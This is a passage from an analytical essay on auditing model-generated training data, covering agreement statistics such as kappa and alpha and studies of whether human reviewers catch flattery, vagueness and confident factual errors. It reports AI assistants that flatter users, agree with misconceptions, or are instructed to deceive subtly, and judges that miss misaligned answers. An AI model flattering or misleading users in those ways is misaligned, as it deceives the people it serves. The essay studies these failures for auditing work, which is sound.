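Alpha and Cohen's kappa are nearly equivalent when two reviewers give unordered verdicts on every example. James calls them mathematically equivalent in this case, but they can differ slightly because alpha is calculated from the pooled verdicts, regardless of who gave them. If reviewer A had flagged all 16 disputed dialogues and B none of them, kappa would rise to 0.31 while alpha stayed at 0.29. This difference rarely matters, and the practical reason to use alpha is that it works with any number of reviewers, with missing verdicts and with ordered scales. Fleiss'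 kappa also handles more than two reviewers, provided every example gets the same number of verdicts.

Researchers often translate these values into words, from "poor" to "almost perfect", using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, 0.29 is "fair". These words are of little use in an audit because the value depends heavily on how common the flaw is.

### What rare flaws do to kappa

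The table shows how agreement between two reviewers changes with the dataset they read. It assumes that each reviewer catches 90% of flawed examples and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Flaw rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 20% | 89% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.13 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, but as flaws get rarer, raw agreement rises slightly and kappa falls sharply. James mentions this by its usual name, the "kappa paradox". The drop makes sense because at a flaw rate of 1%, about 85% of each reviewer's flags are false alarms, and two reviewers' false alarms seldom fall on the same example. A flag from one reviewer is therefore weak evidence in that dataset. But a kappa of 0.13 doesn't show that these reviewers are careless, or that they are worse than a team with a kappa of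 0.7 on a dataset where half the examples are flawed.

A real case shows the same effect. In *COMPORCA*, Glass and Miron (2026) labelled all 4.2 million examples of OpenOrca, a collection of model-written answers used for training. An automated judge read each example five times and decided each time whether the answer delivered what the user had asked for (compliant) or not (noncompliant). To check the judge, they compared its labels with human labels on 300 examples, half of which it had called compliant all five times and half noncompliant all five times. The judge and human labels agreed on 92.0% of the examples, with a kappa of 0.840.

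The invented pair of reviewers also agreed on 92%, with a kappa of 0.29. The kappas differ because chance agreement is only 50% in the half-and-half sample. In the full corpus, 98.7% of the judge's unanimous verdicts are "compliant". When Glass and Miron reweighted the same verdicts to match those proportions, agreement rose to 97.2% and kappa fell to 0.439.

Some statisticians prefer a coefficient that is more stable when one verdict dominates, such as Gwet's AC1, which James lists as a remedy. AC1 is 0.91 for the invented pair, which seems too high for an audit. If the two reviewers had each flagged 12 dialogues with none in common, AC1 would still be 0.86, while kappa would be slightly below zero.

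Publishing the four counts is more informative than publishing any coefficient, because readers can see that at least one reviewer flagged 20 dialogues and that both flagged only 4 of those. They can also see that the coefficient of 0.29 is based on so few flagged dialogues that its confidence interval is wide.

### Agreeing on the wrong verdict

Reviewers can agree closely and still all miss the same flaws. Suppose that of the 1,000 sycophantic answers in the earlier batch of 20,000 dialogues, 600 are blatant and 400 are mild, such as a compliment on the founder's instincts inside an otherwise critical answer. Two reviewers each flag every blatant case and nothing else. Their kappa is 1, but they miss 40% of the flaws.

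Another pair of reviewers also catches 60% each and raises no false alarms, but each reviewer's misses are independent of the other's. Their kappa is only 0.59, yet together they flag 840 of the 1,000 sycophantic answers. This pair gives the better audit despite its lower kappa, as long as the developer looks into every flag, not just those both reviewers raised.

Reviewers are most likely to share a blind spot when they learned the task from the same person. In the study of OpenOrca, the first author wrote the instructions for the automated judge, wrote the codebook for the human labels and labelled 450 examples himself. A volunteer new to the project got 15 minutes of coaching, studied the codebook and relabelled 150 of them. The two agreed on 96.7% of these (kappa 0.933). Glass and Miron conclude only that people can apply the definition consistently. If the definition misclassifies a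 certain kind of answer, both annotators will mislabel it.

### Disagreeing about what is good

Agreement can be low even when reviewers are careful and the guidelines are clear. An answer about the phone-case shop might read, "The numbers don't work in a town this size, but people will clearly love your designs." One reviewer flags the compliment because the model has never seen the designs. Another accepts it, thinking that honest feedback can be kind and that half a sentence of praise won't lead anyone to sign a lease. Both have read the answer carefully and understood the question. Training could get them to agree, but only if someone decides which of them is right about honesty, and the developer should make that decision, not whoever runs the training session.

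There is evidence that differences like this follow from who the reviewers are. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which annotators' demographic background influenced what they judged offensive, and their social and political attitudes influenced what they labelled as sexism. James likewise argues that collapsing disagreement into one label can erase legitimate variation. Experts also disagree over values, so hiring them does not eliminate the problem.

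A written specification helps to some extent, because reviewers can judge whether a response follows the document, which is a narrower question than whether it is good. But many passages in such documents call for tact or judgement, and two reviewers can disagree about what a passage requires just as they can about the response itself. When such disagreements recur, rewriting the passage or the guideline is more useful than taking a majority vote, which settles the label but doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

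### From model-written tests to the audits of 2026

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez, Ringer and colleagues, is an early example of checking generated data. They had language models write 154 datasets for testing how other models behave, from plain yes/no questions to items that took several stages of generation and filtering. Crowdworkers rated the examples as highly relevant to the behaviour being tested and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, in some cases more than with the labels of comparable human-written datasets.

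Two features of that check are worth copying. It measured relevance separately from correctness, so a correctly labelled question that tested nothing of interest could still do badly. It also compared the workers with the labels and not only with one another, which developers need because it estimates how many labels are wrong. At the bottom of the range, as many as one label in ten may have been wrong. Such errors mattered because the same paper used the generated tests to report that larger models more often repeat a user's view back to them, one of the findings that made sycophancy a research topic.

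In the *Specalign* project, two doctoral students and a language model, GPT-5.2, checked the generated pairs and agreed closely. On average, any two of the three agreed 95.6% of the time. All three agreed on 93.7%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.91. Wang and colleagues do not report how many pairs the raters judged. High agreement also does not show whether the raters accepted the labels, because three raters who all rejected a label would raise kappa just as much as three who all accepted it.

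The two published figures allow a guess at whether the raters upheld most of the labels. An agreement of 95.6% and a kappa of 0.91 imply a chance agreement of about 51%, which means that the raters used their two verdicts about equally often. Most likely they marked each answer as obeying or breaking the specification. Every pair should contain one answer of each kind, so mostly correct labels would produce an even split. This is reassuring, but it is an inference, and Wang and colleagues could have made it unnecessary by reporting the share of labels that the raters upheld.

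The third rater, GPT-5.2, is a bigger worry. Wang and colleagues describe it as an independent judge, separate from those used to generate the data, but their cost breakdown lists GPT-5.2 as the model behind both judges used in generation, including the one that picked the rejected answers. A model that misapplies a rule when selecting pairs will probably misapply it again when checking them. Agreement between the two students alone would be better evidence, but Wang and colleagues do not report it for this check.

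They do report agreement for another review, in which the same kind of raters checked the automated grading of trained models. On compliance with the specification, the two students agreed with each other 98.4% of the time and with the automated judge 96.9% of the time. The students saw the judge's scores and indicated whether they accepted them, so this review was not blind. On four other tests, they gave their own verdicts independently and agreed with each other between 95.3% and 100% of the time. These figures give no clear sign that seeing the scores inflated agreement, but the tests differ in too many other ways to rule it out.

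The annotators in *PADMÉ* agreed much less. The project generates pairs of transcripts in which a customer-service agent talks to a simulated user, with one transcript steered to be better on a given criterion. Six people from the authors' company, three software engineers and three computer science researchers, formed two panels of three, and each panel judged 75 pairs. Annotators saw the criterion and the two transcripts, which were in random order, and had to choose one without knowing which was meant to be better. Alpha was 0.35, and the panels were unanimous on 77 of the 150 pairs (51%), compared with the 25% expected if each annotator had chosen at random.

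Rare flaws cannot explain this alpha, because chance agreement is about 50% in a forced choice between two transcripts in random order. The annotators agreed on an average of 67.6% of pairs, and (0.676 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) gives 0.35. Their coefficient is higher than that of the invented reviewers, who agreed 92% of the time.

Agreement also differed between the panels, with an alpha of 0.45 in one and 0.24 in the other. Kappa between individual annotators ranged from 0.12 to 0.63. Someone who hired only one of these panels would have formed quite a different impression of how hard the task is, depending on which one they hired.

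Each annotator also recorded whether a choice was a guess, a leaning or certain. Alpha was 0.55 on the 41 pairs where all three annotators were certain and 0.27 on the rest, so some of the disagreement was probably guesswork. But annotators sometimes disagreed even when they were certain. The published counts for every two annotators on a panel add up to 176 cases in which both said they were certain, and in 39 of those (22%) they chose opposite transcripts. They may have weighed different things, or one of them may have overlooked something.

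This matters for the project's main result, the match between its generated labels and the panels' majority votes. In about half the pairs the majority was two against one, so a single different annotator could have reversed it. *PADMÉ* also reports how alpha changes when the generated label replaces one of the three annotators, averaged over which annotator it replaces. On the unfiltered pairs, alpha goes from 0.350 to 0.372, so the label matched the annotators about as well as they matched one another. After filtering, the same substitution raises alpha from 0.383 to 0.496, so the label then matches the panel better than a typical member does.

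For OpenOrca, Glass and Miron drew 150 examples that the judge had labelled noncompliant in all five readings, 150 that it had labelled compliant in all five, and 150 on which its readings had split. A random sample of 450 would have contained about six that were unanimously labelled noncompliant. The first author labelled the examples without seeing the judge's votes. He confirmed 86.7% of the unanimous noncompliant labels and 97.3% of the unanimous compliant ones.

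The 97.3% figure means that 4 of the 150 supposedly compliant examples were noncompliant. The compliant group has about 4.0 million examples, so the same error rate would put about 107,000 noncompliant answers in it, twice as many as the 54,000 in the group that the judge unanimously called noncompliant. The unanimous label would then capture only about 30% of the noncompliance in the two groups. Glass and Miron give the same percentage but draw no conclusion from it, because it depends on four examples. The estimate is imprecise, with an exact interval for 4 in 150 of 0.7% to 6.7%, but even the low end means about 29,000 missed answers. When flaws are rare, a large group that looks clean can still contain most of them, so an audit has to take a large sample from that group to estimate how many there are.

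Blinding was most thorough in a study of test answers rather than training data. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put harmful advice about money or extreme sports into a model's prompt and counted how often the model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to other questions. The advice appeared either as examples of the assistant's own replies, which encouraged the model to continue the pattern, or as documents to consult. An automated judge graded the answers. To check its grades, the researchers drew 80 answers at random from each of the four combinations of topic and format. Two annotators saw only an anonymous number, the question and the answer, so they did not know the topic of the advice, its format or the judge's grade.

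The annotators disagreed on 6 of the 320 answers (98.1% agreement, kappa 0.924), and another blinded rater settled those. By the final labels, 47 answers were misaligned. The judge had caught 40 of them, a sensitivity of 85.1%, and wrongly flagged 3 other answers. That sensitivity is measured against the human labels, so it doesn't show what share of misaligned answers the annotators themselves missed.

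Liu and colleagues then had one rater read 80 more answers, again blind, from experiments where they thought the judge might do worse, including borderline cases chosen on purpose. The rater confirmed all 14 of the judge's flags and found 20 more misaligned answers. In one group of 11, where the prompt told Google's Gemini model to continue in the style of the harmful replies, the rater flagged all 11 and the judge flagged 2. The judge's sensitivity on these 80 answers was 41%, less than half its value on the random sample. Because there was only one rater, we can't know whether another would have confirmed the 20 additional flags, which is where a second opinion would have been most useful.

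### Why the figures are so far apart

| Audit | Question put to reviewers | Examples with more than one verdict | Average raw agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Is this answer misaligned? | 320 | 98.1% | kappa 0.92 |
| Glass and Miron | Does this answer deliver what the user asked for? | 150 | 96.7% | kappa 0.93 |
| Wang and colleagues | Does this answer obey or break the specification? | not stated with the result | 95.6% | kappa 0.91 |
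| *PADMÉ* | Which transcript is better on this criterion? | 150 pairs | 67.6% | alpha 0.35 |

The main reason is probably that a narrow rule is easier to apply than an open judgement of quality. Many of the requests in OpenOrca have no possible answer, for example because a passage does not contain the fact in question. Under the OpenOrca codebook, answering "not enough information" is compliant if the request offers that option and noncompliant if it doesn't. Two people who have learned this rule will nearly always agree, but someone who hasn't might reasonably think that a truthful "the passage does not say" is a good answer in both cases. A different language model given the same instructions as the judge seemed to apply this looser standard, and labelled only 19.5% of the unanimously noncompliant examples noncompliant.

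Narrowness is only part of the explanation. Within *PADMÉ*, the unfiltered labels matched the majority in 90% of pairs for friendliness, 68% for whether the agent solved the customer's problem and 62% for clarity. Friendliness isn't a narrow rule, but coldness is visible in almost any line of a transcript, while a reviewer judging clarity has to imagine what a customer would understand. The size of the difference between transcripts also mattered. Labels matched in 80% of pairs when the steering was meant to produce a good and a bad transcript, and in 66% when it was meant to produce a bad and a passable one. Length does not seem to have lowered the match rate, since the telecom transcripts were the longest, with a median of 48 messages, and had the highest rate of the four domains, at 79%.

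The make-up of the samples also raises some of the agreement coefficients. The first author labeled 241 of the 450 OpenOrca examples noncompliant, which is close to the even split that gives the highest kappa for a given accuracy. If each annotator was right about 98% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the same two people would reach a kappa of only about 0.68 in a dataset with 4% noncompliance. Roughly 15% of the answers that Liu and colleagues sampled were misaligned, also far more than most developers would expect in data they plan to train on.

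Auditing for mild flattery, vagueness or empty hedging is probably more like judging clarity than spotting a refusal. A developer can raise agreement by replacing "Is this answer sycophantic?" with a narrower question, such as "Does the answer state that likely sales do not cover the rent?" Reviewers would rarely disagree about that, but they would also pass an answer that gives the correct sum and then assures the founder that an instinct like hers is seldom wrong. Agreement rises partly because the narrower question leaves out the cases that divide reviewers.

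### What papers say about their annotators

The audits above are better documented than many. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined how papers from the main language processing conferences between 2018 and 2025 described human annotation. They treated each annotation task separately, because one paper may use experts for one task and crowdworkers for another. For every task they recorded 26 details, including who the annotators were, how many items they judged, what they earned, what training they had and how the researchers handled disagreement. The dataset covers 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers.

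Papers frequently stated how they recruited annotators, what expertise the annotators had and how much they annotated. They often left out training, language proficiency, pay, social background, how disagreements were settled and the agreement values, so readers often can't tell how consistent the verdicts were. Reporting has improved over the years. The gaps were especially common in studies where people evaluate a model's output, the use of annotation closest to an audit of generated data.

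A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted these details. Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked it against 72 tasks that people had annotated and then discussed until they settled on a final record. The model's alpha against this record was 0.606, and the alpha between the human annotators before discussion was 0.585. The model did about as well as a person, but neither value is high, even though the readers were academics extracting facts from academic papers. Vague reporting in those papers is surely part of the reason. The team dropped 20 of the 61 papers it first selected for close reading, either because the readers could not settle how many annotation tasks a paper contained or because a paper contained more than three that were hard to annotate.

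Even when a paper reports agreement, the figure can be misleading. The 2023 survey of dataset publications found, in James's summary, that many give kappa or a similar coefficient without taking into account class imbalance, sample size or the annotators' expertise. If the flaw rate isn't reported, a kappa of 0.4 could come from careless reviewers in a dataset where half the examples are flawed, or from the careful pair in the earlier table, who catch 90% of flaws in a dataset where only one example in twenty has one.

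## Studies that ask reviewers which answer is better

Reviewers may agree with one another only because they all like flattery. Most of the relevant studies ask reviewers which answer they prefer, which measures how much a flaw reduces an answer's chance of being chosen but seldom shows whether the reviewers noticed the flaw.

### Pairs that differ in one flaw

Two ordinary answers to the same question differ in many ways at once, so nobody can tell whether reviewers preferred one because of flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore construct their pairs. GPT-4o answers a question, rewrites the answer to add one feature, and then rewrites the result to remove it. Reviewers compare the two rewrites and never see the original. The second rewrite is needed because a model rewriting a text also makes changes nobody requested, such as to word choice and polish, and this way both answers contain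 them.

For flattery, the instruction is to make the answer more agreeable, such as by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, without going over the top. An answer about the phone-case shop might gain the opening "You're right that a small town can use something handmade" and keep its calculation about the rent. This is mild flattery, the kind auditors most need to know about. The instruction for the other rewrite is to remove all language that validates the user, which may leave the answer a little colder than a model would normally write it. Some reviewers could be voting for the flattering version only because they dislike that coldness.

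The flattery pairs use questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The pairs for length, jargon and list formatting use questions that users had asked models on Arena. Crowdworkers from the United States and the United Kingdom judged these four sets. They could declare a tie and had to write a short justification. Each judged at most three pairs per set, so unlike an auditor with 200 dialogues to read, they had little time to get bored or work out what the experiment was about.

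The majority chose the flattering version about half the time, the longer version 33.7% of the time and the jargon-laden version 20.9% of the time. These figures seem to exclude pairs without a majority, because 33.7% is 30 of 89 and 20.9% is 19 of 91, and 89 and 91 are the numbers of pairs left after excluding them. For flattery 85 pairs were left, so a rate of 50% has a 95% interval from about 39% to 61%. Crowdworkers therefore minded flattery less than jargon, but they may have been slightly for it or slightly against it.

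The automated judges GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, much more often than people did. All three are old models, and their successors may do better. Reward models, which score answers during training, chose it slightly less often than people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of the flattery pairs, where random choice would give 50%. An automated judge can therefore match people's overall rate and still be a poor substitute for them on individual pairs.

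Isolating a feature can also reverse people's apparent preference for it. In 2,500 existing pairs from the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had any. In the manufactured pairs, the figure was 20.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating the feature made it more noticeable. Another possible explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers comes with real technical content, which people want. Either way, a reviewer who rejects a flaw in a controlled pair may well accept it in an ordinary answer.

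### Three votes and a coin

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report how well the three judges of each pair agreed. They count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, and average over the pairs. The resulting percentages are less impressive than they look, because guessing also scores high on this measure. Three people flipping coins between two answers are unanimous a quarter of the time, so they score 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 75%.

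| Feature added | Judges | Pairs kept | Unanimous pairs (calculated from the score) | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | three of the authors | 98 | 56 | 85.7% |
| List formatting | crowdworkers | 95 | 40 | 80.7% |
| Jargon | crowdworkers | 91 | 29 | 77.3% |
| Flattery | crowdworkers | 85 | 19 | 74.1% |
| Length | crowdworkers | 89 | 14 | 71.9% |

For flattery and length, reviewers were unanimous about as often as expected by chance. For length, they were unanimous on 14 pairs, somewhat fewer than the roughly 22 expected if they had flipped coins.

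Tie votes complicate the comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues filtered out "examples with ties or fully split votes", but it is unclear what they did when two people chose the same answer and one declared a tie. If those pairs stayed in as two-to-one votes, the baseline is lower than 75%. If each reviewer had no preference, declared a tie 10% of the time and otherwise chose at random, about 85 of 100 pairs would have a majority, which matches the number for flattery. The expected score would be 73.8%, almost exactly the published 74.1%.

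Strong but opposed tastes would also produce this result. If half of the crowdworkers loved being agreed with and the other half hated it, random groups of three would split just as often as groups of people who didn't care. The score is also poor at detecting a shared leaning. If every reviewer rejected flattery 60% of the time, the expected score without ties would be only 76%, and with 85 pairs chance alone can move it by about three points in either direction. So the table rules out a strong common verdict on mild flattery, but it could easily miss a weak common dislike.

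### Who rejected the vague answers

The result for vagueness, the apparent exception, doesn't show that crowdworkers catch this flaw. The questions required domain knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged all the pairs instead of crowdworkers. They chose the vague version far less often than the reward models, which chose it about 61% of the time, and they were unanimous on 56 of 98 pairs, where random choices would give about 25.

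Those authors knew what the experiment was about and what a vague rewrite looked like. GPT-4o was instructed to sound comprehensive by touching briefly on many aspects without enough detail on any of them. For a question about how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions, one version discusses particular families of models, while the other has headings such as "Data Utilization", "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges" with almost nothing under each. A specialist who has read the instruction will immediately recognise the second version as the vague one.

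The team also picked questions on which vagueness would be a clear flaw. Of the 100 questions, 78 were human-written research questions about language processing, and a model generated the other 22 on similar topics. The result therefore applies to experts who read technical answers in their own field. The study did not test the paper's suggestion that ordinary annotators let vagueness pass, so it does not show whether crowdworkers would reject vague advice about a phone-case shop. A fair comparison would require giving crowdworkers and experts the same pairs.

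### What existing preference data rewards

The idea that human preferences teach models to flatter owes much to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer, and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features. It decided, for example, which answer was more truthful, which was more polite and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the crowdworkers' choices:

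P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ turns the sum into the probability that people prefer A. A weight of 0.24, for instance, would raise that probability from 50% to 56% when the answers are equal on every other feature.

The largest effect of any feature was about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped an answer. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters, so the 23 features captured a good deal of what the crowdworkers responded to. But for agreement, GPT-4 labeled only which answer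 agreed better with the user, not whether the user was right. An annotator who preferred an answer that agreed with a correct statement would therefore have added to the same weight as one who preferred flattery.

The other human study in the paper used users who held misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 of these, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, though they acknowledge that a few may turn out to be true. For each one, five crowdworkers saw the prompt and two answers, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed convincingly. The workers were simply asked which answer was better and were not allowed to look anything up.

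The comparison was deliberately hard, because the agreeing answers came from a model instructed to deceive people subtly, and a preference model picked the best of 4,096 attempts. The corrections were not selected this way. People still tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true, which served as a rough measure of difficulty. The preference model behind Claude 2, trained partly on human judgements, chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time for the most difficult group.

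In this experiment, crowdworkers who chose the sycophantic answer probably often did miss the flaw, because they lacked the knowledge to notice it. A reviewer who doesn't know what colour the sun is from space can't see that an answer confirming the user's belief goes beyond the facts. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, at least not by design, so the sycophantic answers did not flatter them. In the modern-art pairs, the agreement is visible on the page, so reviewers can spot it without outside knowledge.

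### The same data, with the user's claims checked

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) returned to preference data and added the distinction that the 2023 regression lacked by having an automated judge classify each user claim as, for instance, valid, contested or invalid. The judge then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check of 299 examples, its verdicts matched the majority of three of the researchers on 275 (92%).

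They applied it to three datasets: hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena (Arena's older name) and Community Alignment, for which people in five countries compared four answers at a time. In every dataset, the most common result was that the preferred answer and the alternative were equally agreeable. Where they differed, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one. The share of pairs in which it was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points for hh-rlhf, 8.6 for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment.

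These effects are small, but for hh-rlhf, the dataset the two papers share, the 2026 figure is not obviously smaller than the 2023 one. In the 2026 analysis, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 59% of pairs, excluding ties, compared with about 56% for the strongest features in the 2023 regression. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the regression holds other features constant and the 2026 analysis does not. The 2026 paper adds a breakdown by whether the user deserved agreement.

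| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or other people | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or other people | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That fits hh-rlhf, where the margin nearly vanishes when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter, but it fits Chatbot Arena poorly, where such claims have the largest margin in the table. Some of this may be noise, since the minimum for including a slice was only a little over 100 pairs, and at that size a margin could be off by about 15 points. Still, I would not use these results to tell a developer that human preferences are safe in this respect.

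Differences in instructions and reviewers between datasets may explain much of the spread. The hh-rlhf crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. On Arena, users voted on answers to their own questions. Someone who has just described a quarrel with their sister has a stake in which reply is kinder to them, unlike an auditor reading the same account. In Community Alignment, where annotators took part in a study of diverse values, answers sometimes lost votes for inappropriate validation.

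Guidelines can also build in this preference. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained for 1,000 steps on such criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and they used automated graders in training. But human reviewers also receive written criteria, which could easily include an instruction such as "choose the more supportive answer".

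### How users rate a flattering assistant

A developer could ask people how satisfied they were instead of asking them to compare pairs of answers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested which kinds of assistant people rate highly. They used instructions to create objective, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and kept a baseline version without such instructions. Each of 200 participants discussed three policy topics, including the four-day working week, with one of the four assistants and then rated it on five-point scales.

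| Assistant | Correct after a user pushes back | Answers that validate the user |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 50.1% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 78.4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 94.3% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 94.3% |

These figures come from separate automated tests of the assistants. Participants' ratings nearly reversed the order at the top of the table. The objective assistant scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. It received these lower ratings even though it had been instructed to remain respectful and not to disagree for its own sake.

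However, neither sycophantic assistant scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. Naveed and Fain think this may be because the baseline was already quite sycophantic. The ratings also did not fall, which is a problem for an audit. Users rated an assistant that kept 60% of its answers correct under pressure much the same as one that kept 9%.

That comparison is a little unfair to the participants. They were discussing whether governments should ban single-use plastics, so the assistants had few chances to be plainly wrong, and each person used only one assistant and couldn't compare it with another. As Naveed and Fain point out, the results do not show that anyone knowingly preferred incorrect answers. Their instructions to the assistants also changed tone along with agreement, so people may have rated the objective assistant lower because of how it disagreed.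 A warmer assistant that disagreed just as often might have done better.

Approval also did not match usefulness very closely. In a second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four assistants. Those with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with about 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one, but an automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

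### Choosing flattery and missing it

The 50% from the modern-art pairs can arise in very different ways, so it can't be read as a detection rate or taken to mean that crowdworkers miss half of all mild flattery. These invented groups of reviewers each reach 50% in a different way.

| Reviewers who notice the flattery | Of these, choose the flattering answer | Of the rest, choose the flattering answer | Flattering answer chosen overall |
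|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 65% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | – | 50% |

The reviewers in the top row cannot detect flattery, while those in the bottom row always detect it but half of them like it. A reviewer's choice therefore doesn't show whether they noticed the flattery. Someone may also pick the frank answer because it is shorter, without noticing that the other one flatters the user.

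Some evidence suggests that some people who choose a sycophantic assistant know what they are getting. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic system was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were more likely than others to say they did so because it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging system more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

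Many participants therefore seem to have chosen the sycophantic system for company rather than because they mistook it for the best adviser. This does not prove that they noticed the flattery. A person might say "It understood me best" after seeing through the compliments and enjoying them anyway, or after believing every word.

The crowdworkers in the flattery study wrote justifications for their choices, which could have helped show whether they noticed the flattery. A reviewer who wrote "the other one just tells them what they want to hear" would clearly have noticed it. Not mentioning flattery would be weaker evidence that a reviewer missed it, because people don't list everything they notice in a four-minute task. Bharadwaj and colleagues do not report how often the justifications mentioned agreement or praise.

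A better design is to ask reviewers two questions about the same pair. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) does this for a different purpose. Its 100 annotators, all from a university, compared an AI's answer with one from a real user of an online platform. They said which looked more human and, separately, which they would rather like or endorse. For flattery, the questions could be "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer flatters the user more?"

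With manufactured pairs, the researcher knows the correct reply to the second question and can estimate how many reviewers recognise the flattery. Those who don't will guess right half the time, so if 80% of replies are correct, about 60% of reviewers recognised it (2 × 80% − 100%) and 20% guessed right. Cross-tabulating the two replies shows whether people who recognise flattery still vote for it.

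Reviewers should say which answer they prefer before they are asked about flattery, and on a separate page, because the flattery question tells them what to look for. Even in this order, the flattery question measures what people notice when prompted, and an unprompted reviewer would probably notice less. Each person should judge very few pairs, because after the first one they know the study is about flattery. A different design asks reviewers to rate a single answer directly for sycophancy, which is closer to what an audit needs.

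Until someone separates the two, preference votes are a poor way to check labels for honesty. In a set of 1,000 generated pairs, the frank answer might be marked as chosen and a mildly flattering one as rejected, with every label correct by the developer's specification. If crowdworkers voted on which answer is better and split as they did over modern art, the majority would contradict about 500 labels. A developer who trusted the vote would throw out half of a sound dataset or, worse, reverse those labels and train the model to flatter.

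## Studies that ask reviewers to find the flaw

Some researchers have asked reviewers whether an answer has a flaw instead of which answer is better. To score reviewers' judgments of factual errors, the researchers can check the answers themselves or use an existing answer key. Flattery has no answer key, so they instruct a model to flatter and count its answers as flattering.

### Errors in a confident tone

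*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether the tone of a model's output affects how many errors people find in it. Language models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to sound either cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritative and knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each output, such as whether it contained a factual error, misrepresented the request or repeated itself. Because the instruction might also change how many errors the model made, the researchers carefully checked 300 outputs themselves and used their own verdicts as an estimate of the truth.

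Each cell gives the share of answers that the crowdworkers flagged, followed by the share that the researchers flagged.

| Error | Cautious tone | No instruction | Assertive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 7.1% / 12.5% | 4.3% / 20.3% | 2.2% / 24.6% |
| Misrepresents the request | 8.5% / 14.6% | 5.0% / 15.2% | 2.6% / 19.3% |
| Repetition | 2.3% / 4.2% | 3.2% / 5.1% | 1.2% / 10.5% |
| Irrelevant content | 14.6% / 14.6% | 6.3% / 10.2% | 3.9% / 5.3% |

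Assertive answers contained about twice as many factual errors as cautious ones by the researchers' count, yet the crowdworkers flagged less than a third as many. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may be why the researchers found fewer errors in them.

These are rates for whole groups of answers, so they don't show which individual errors the crowdworkers caught. Even if every flag had marked a real error, the crowdworkers would have caught 9% of the factual errors in assertive answers (2.2 / 24.6), 21% in answers with no instruction and 57% in cautious ones.

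The limit for assertive answers is fairly reliable. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 14 errors among 57 assertive answers, excluding refusals, which gives an exact confidence interval of about 14% to 38% for the error rate. Even if the rate were 14%, the crowdworkers would have caught no more than one error in six. For cautious answers, the percentages are consistent with 6 errors among 48, with an interval of about 5% to 25%, so the crowdworkers may have caught nearly all the errors or fewer than a third.

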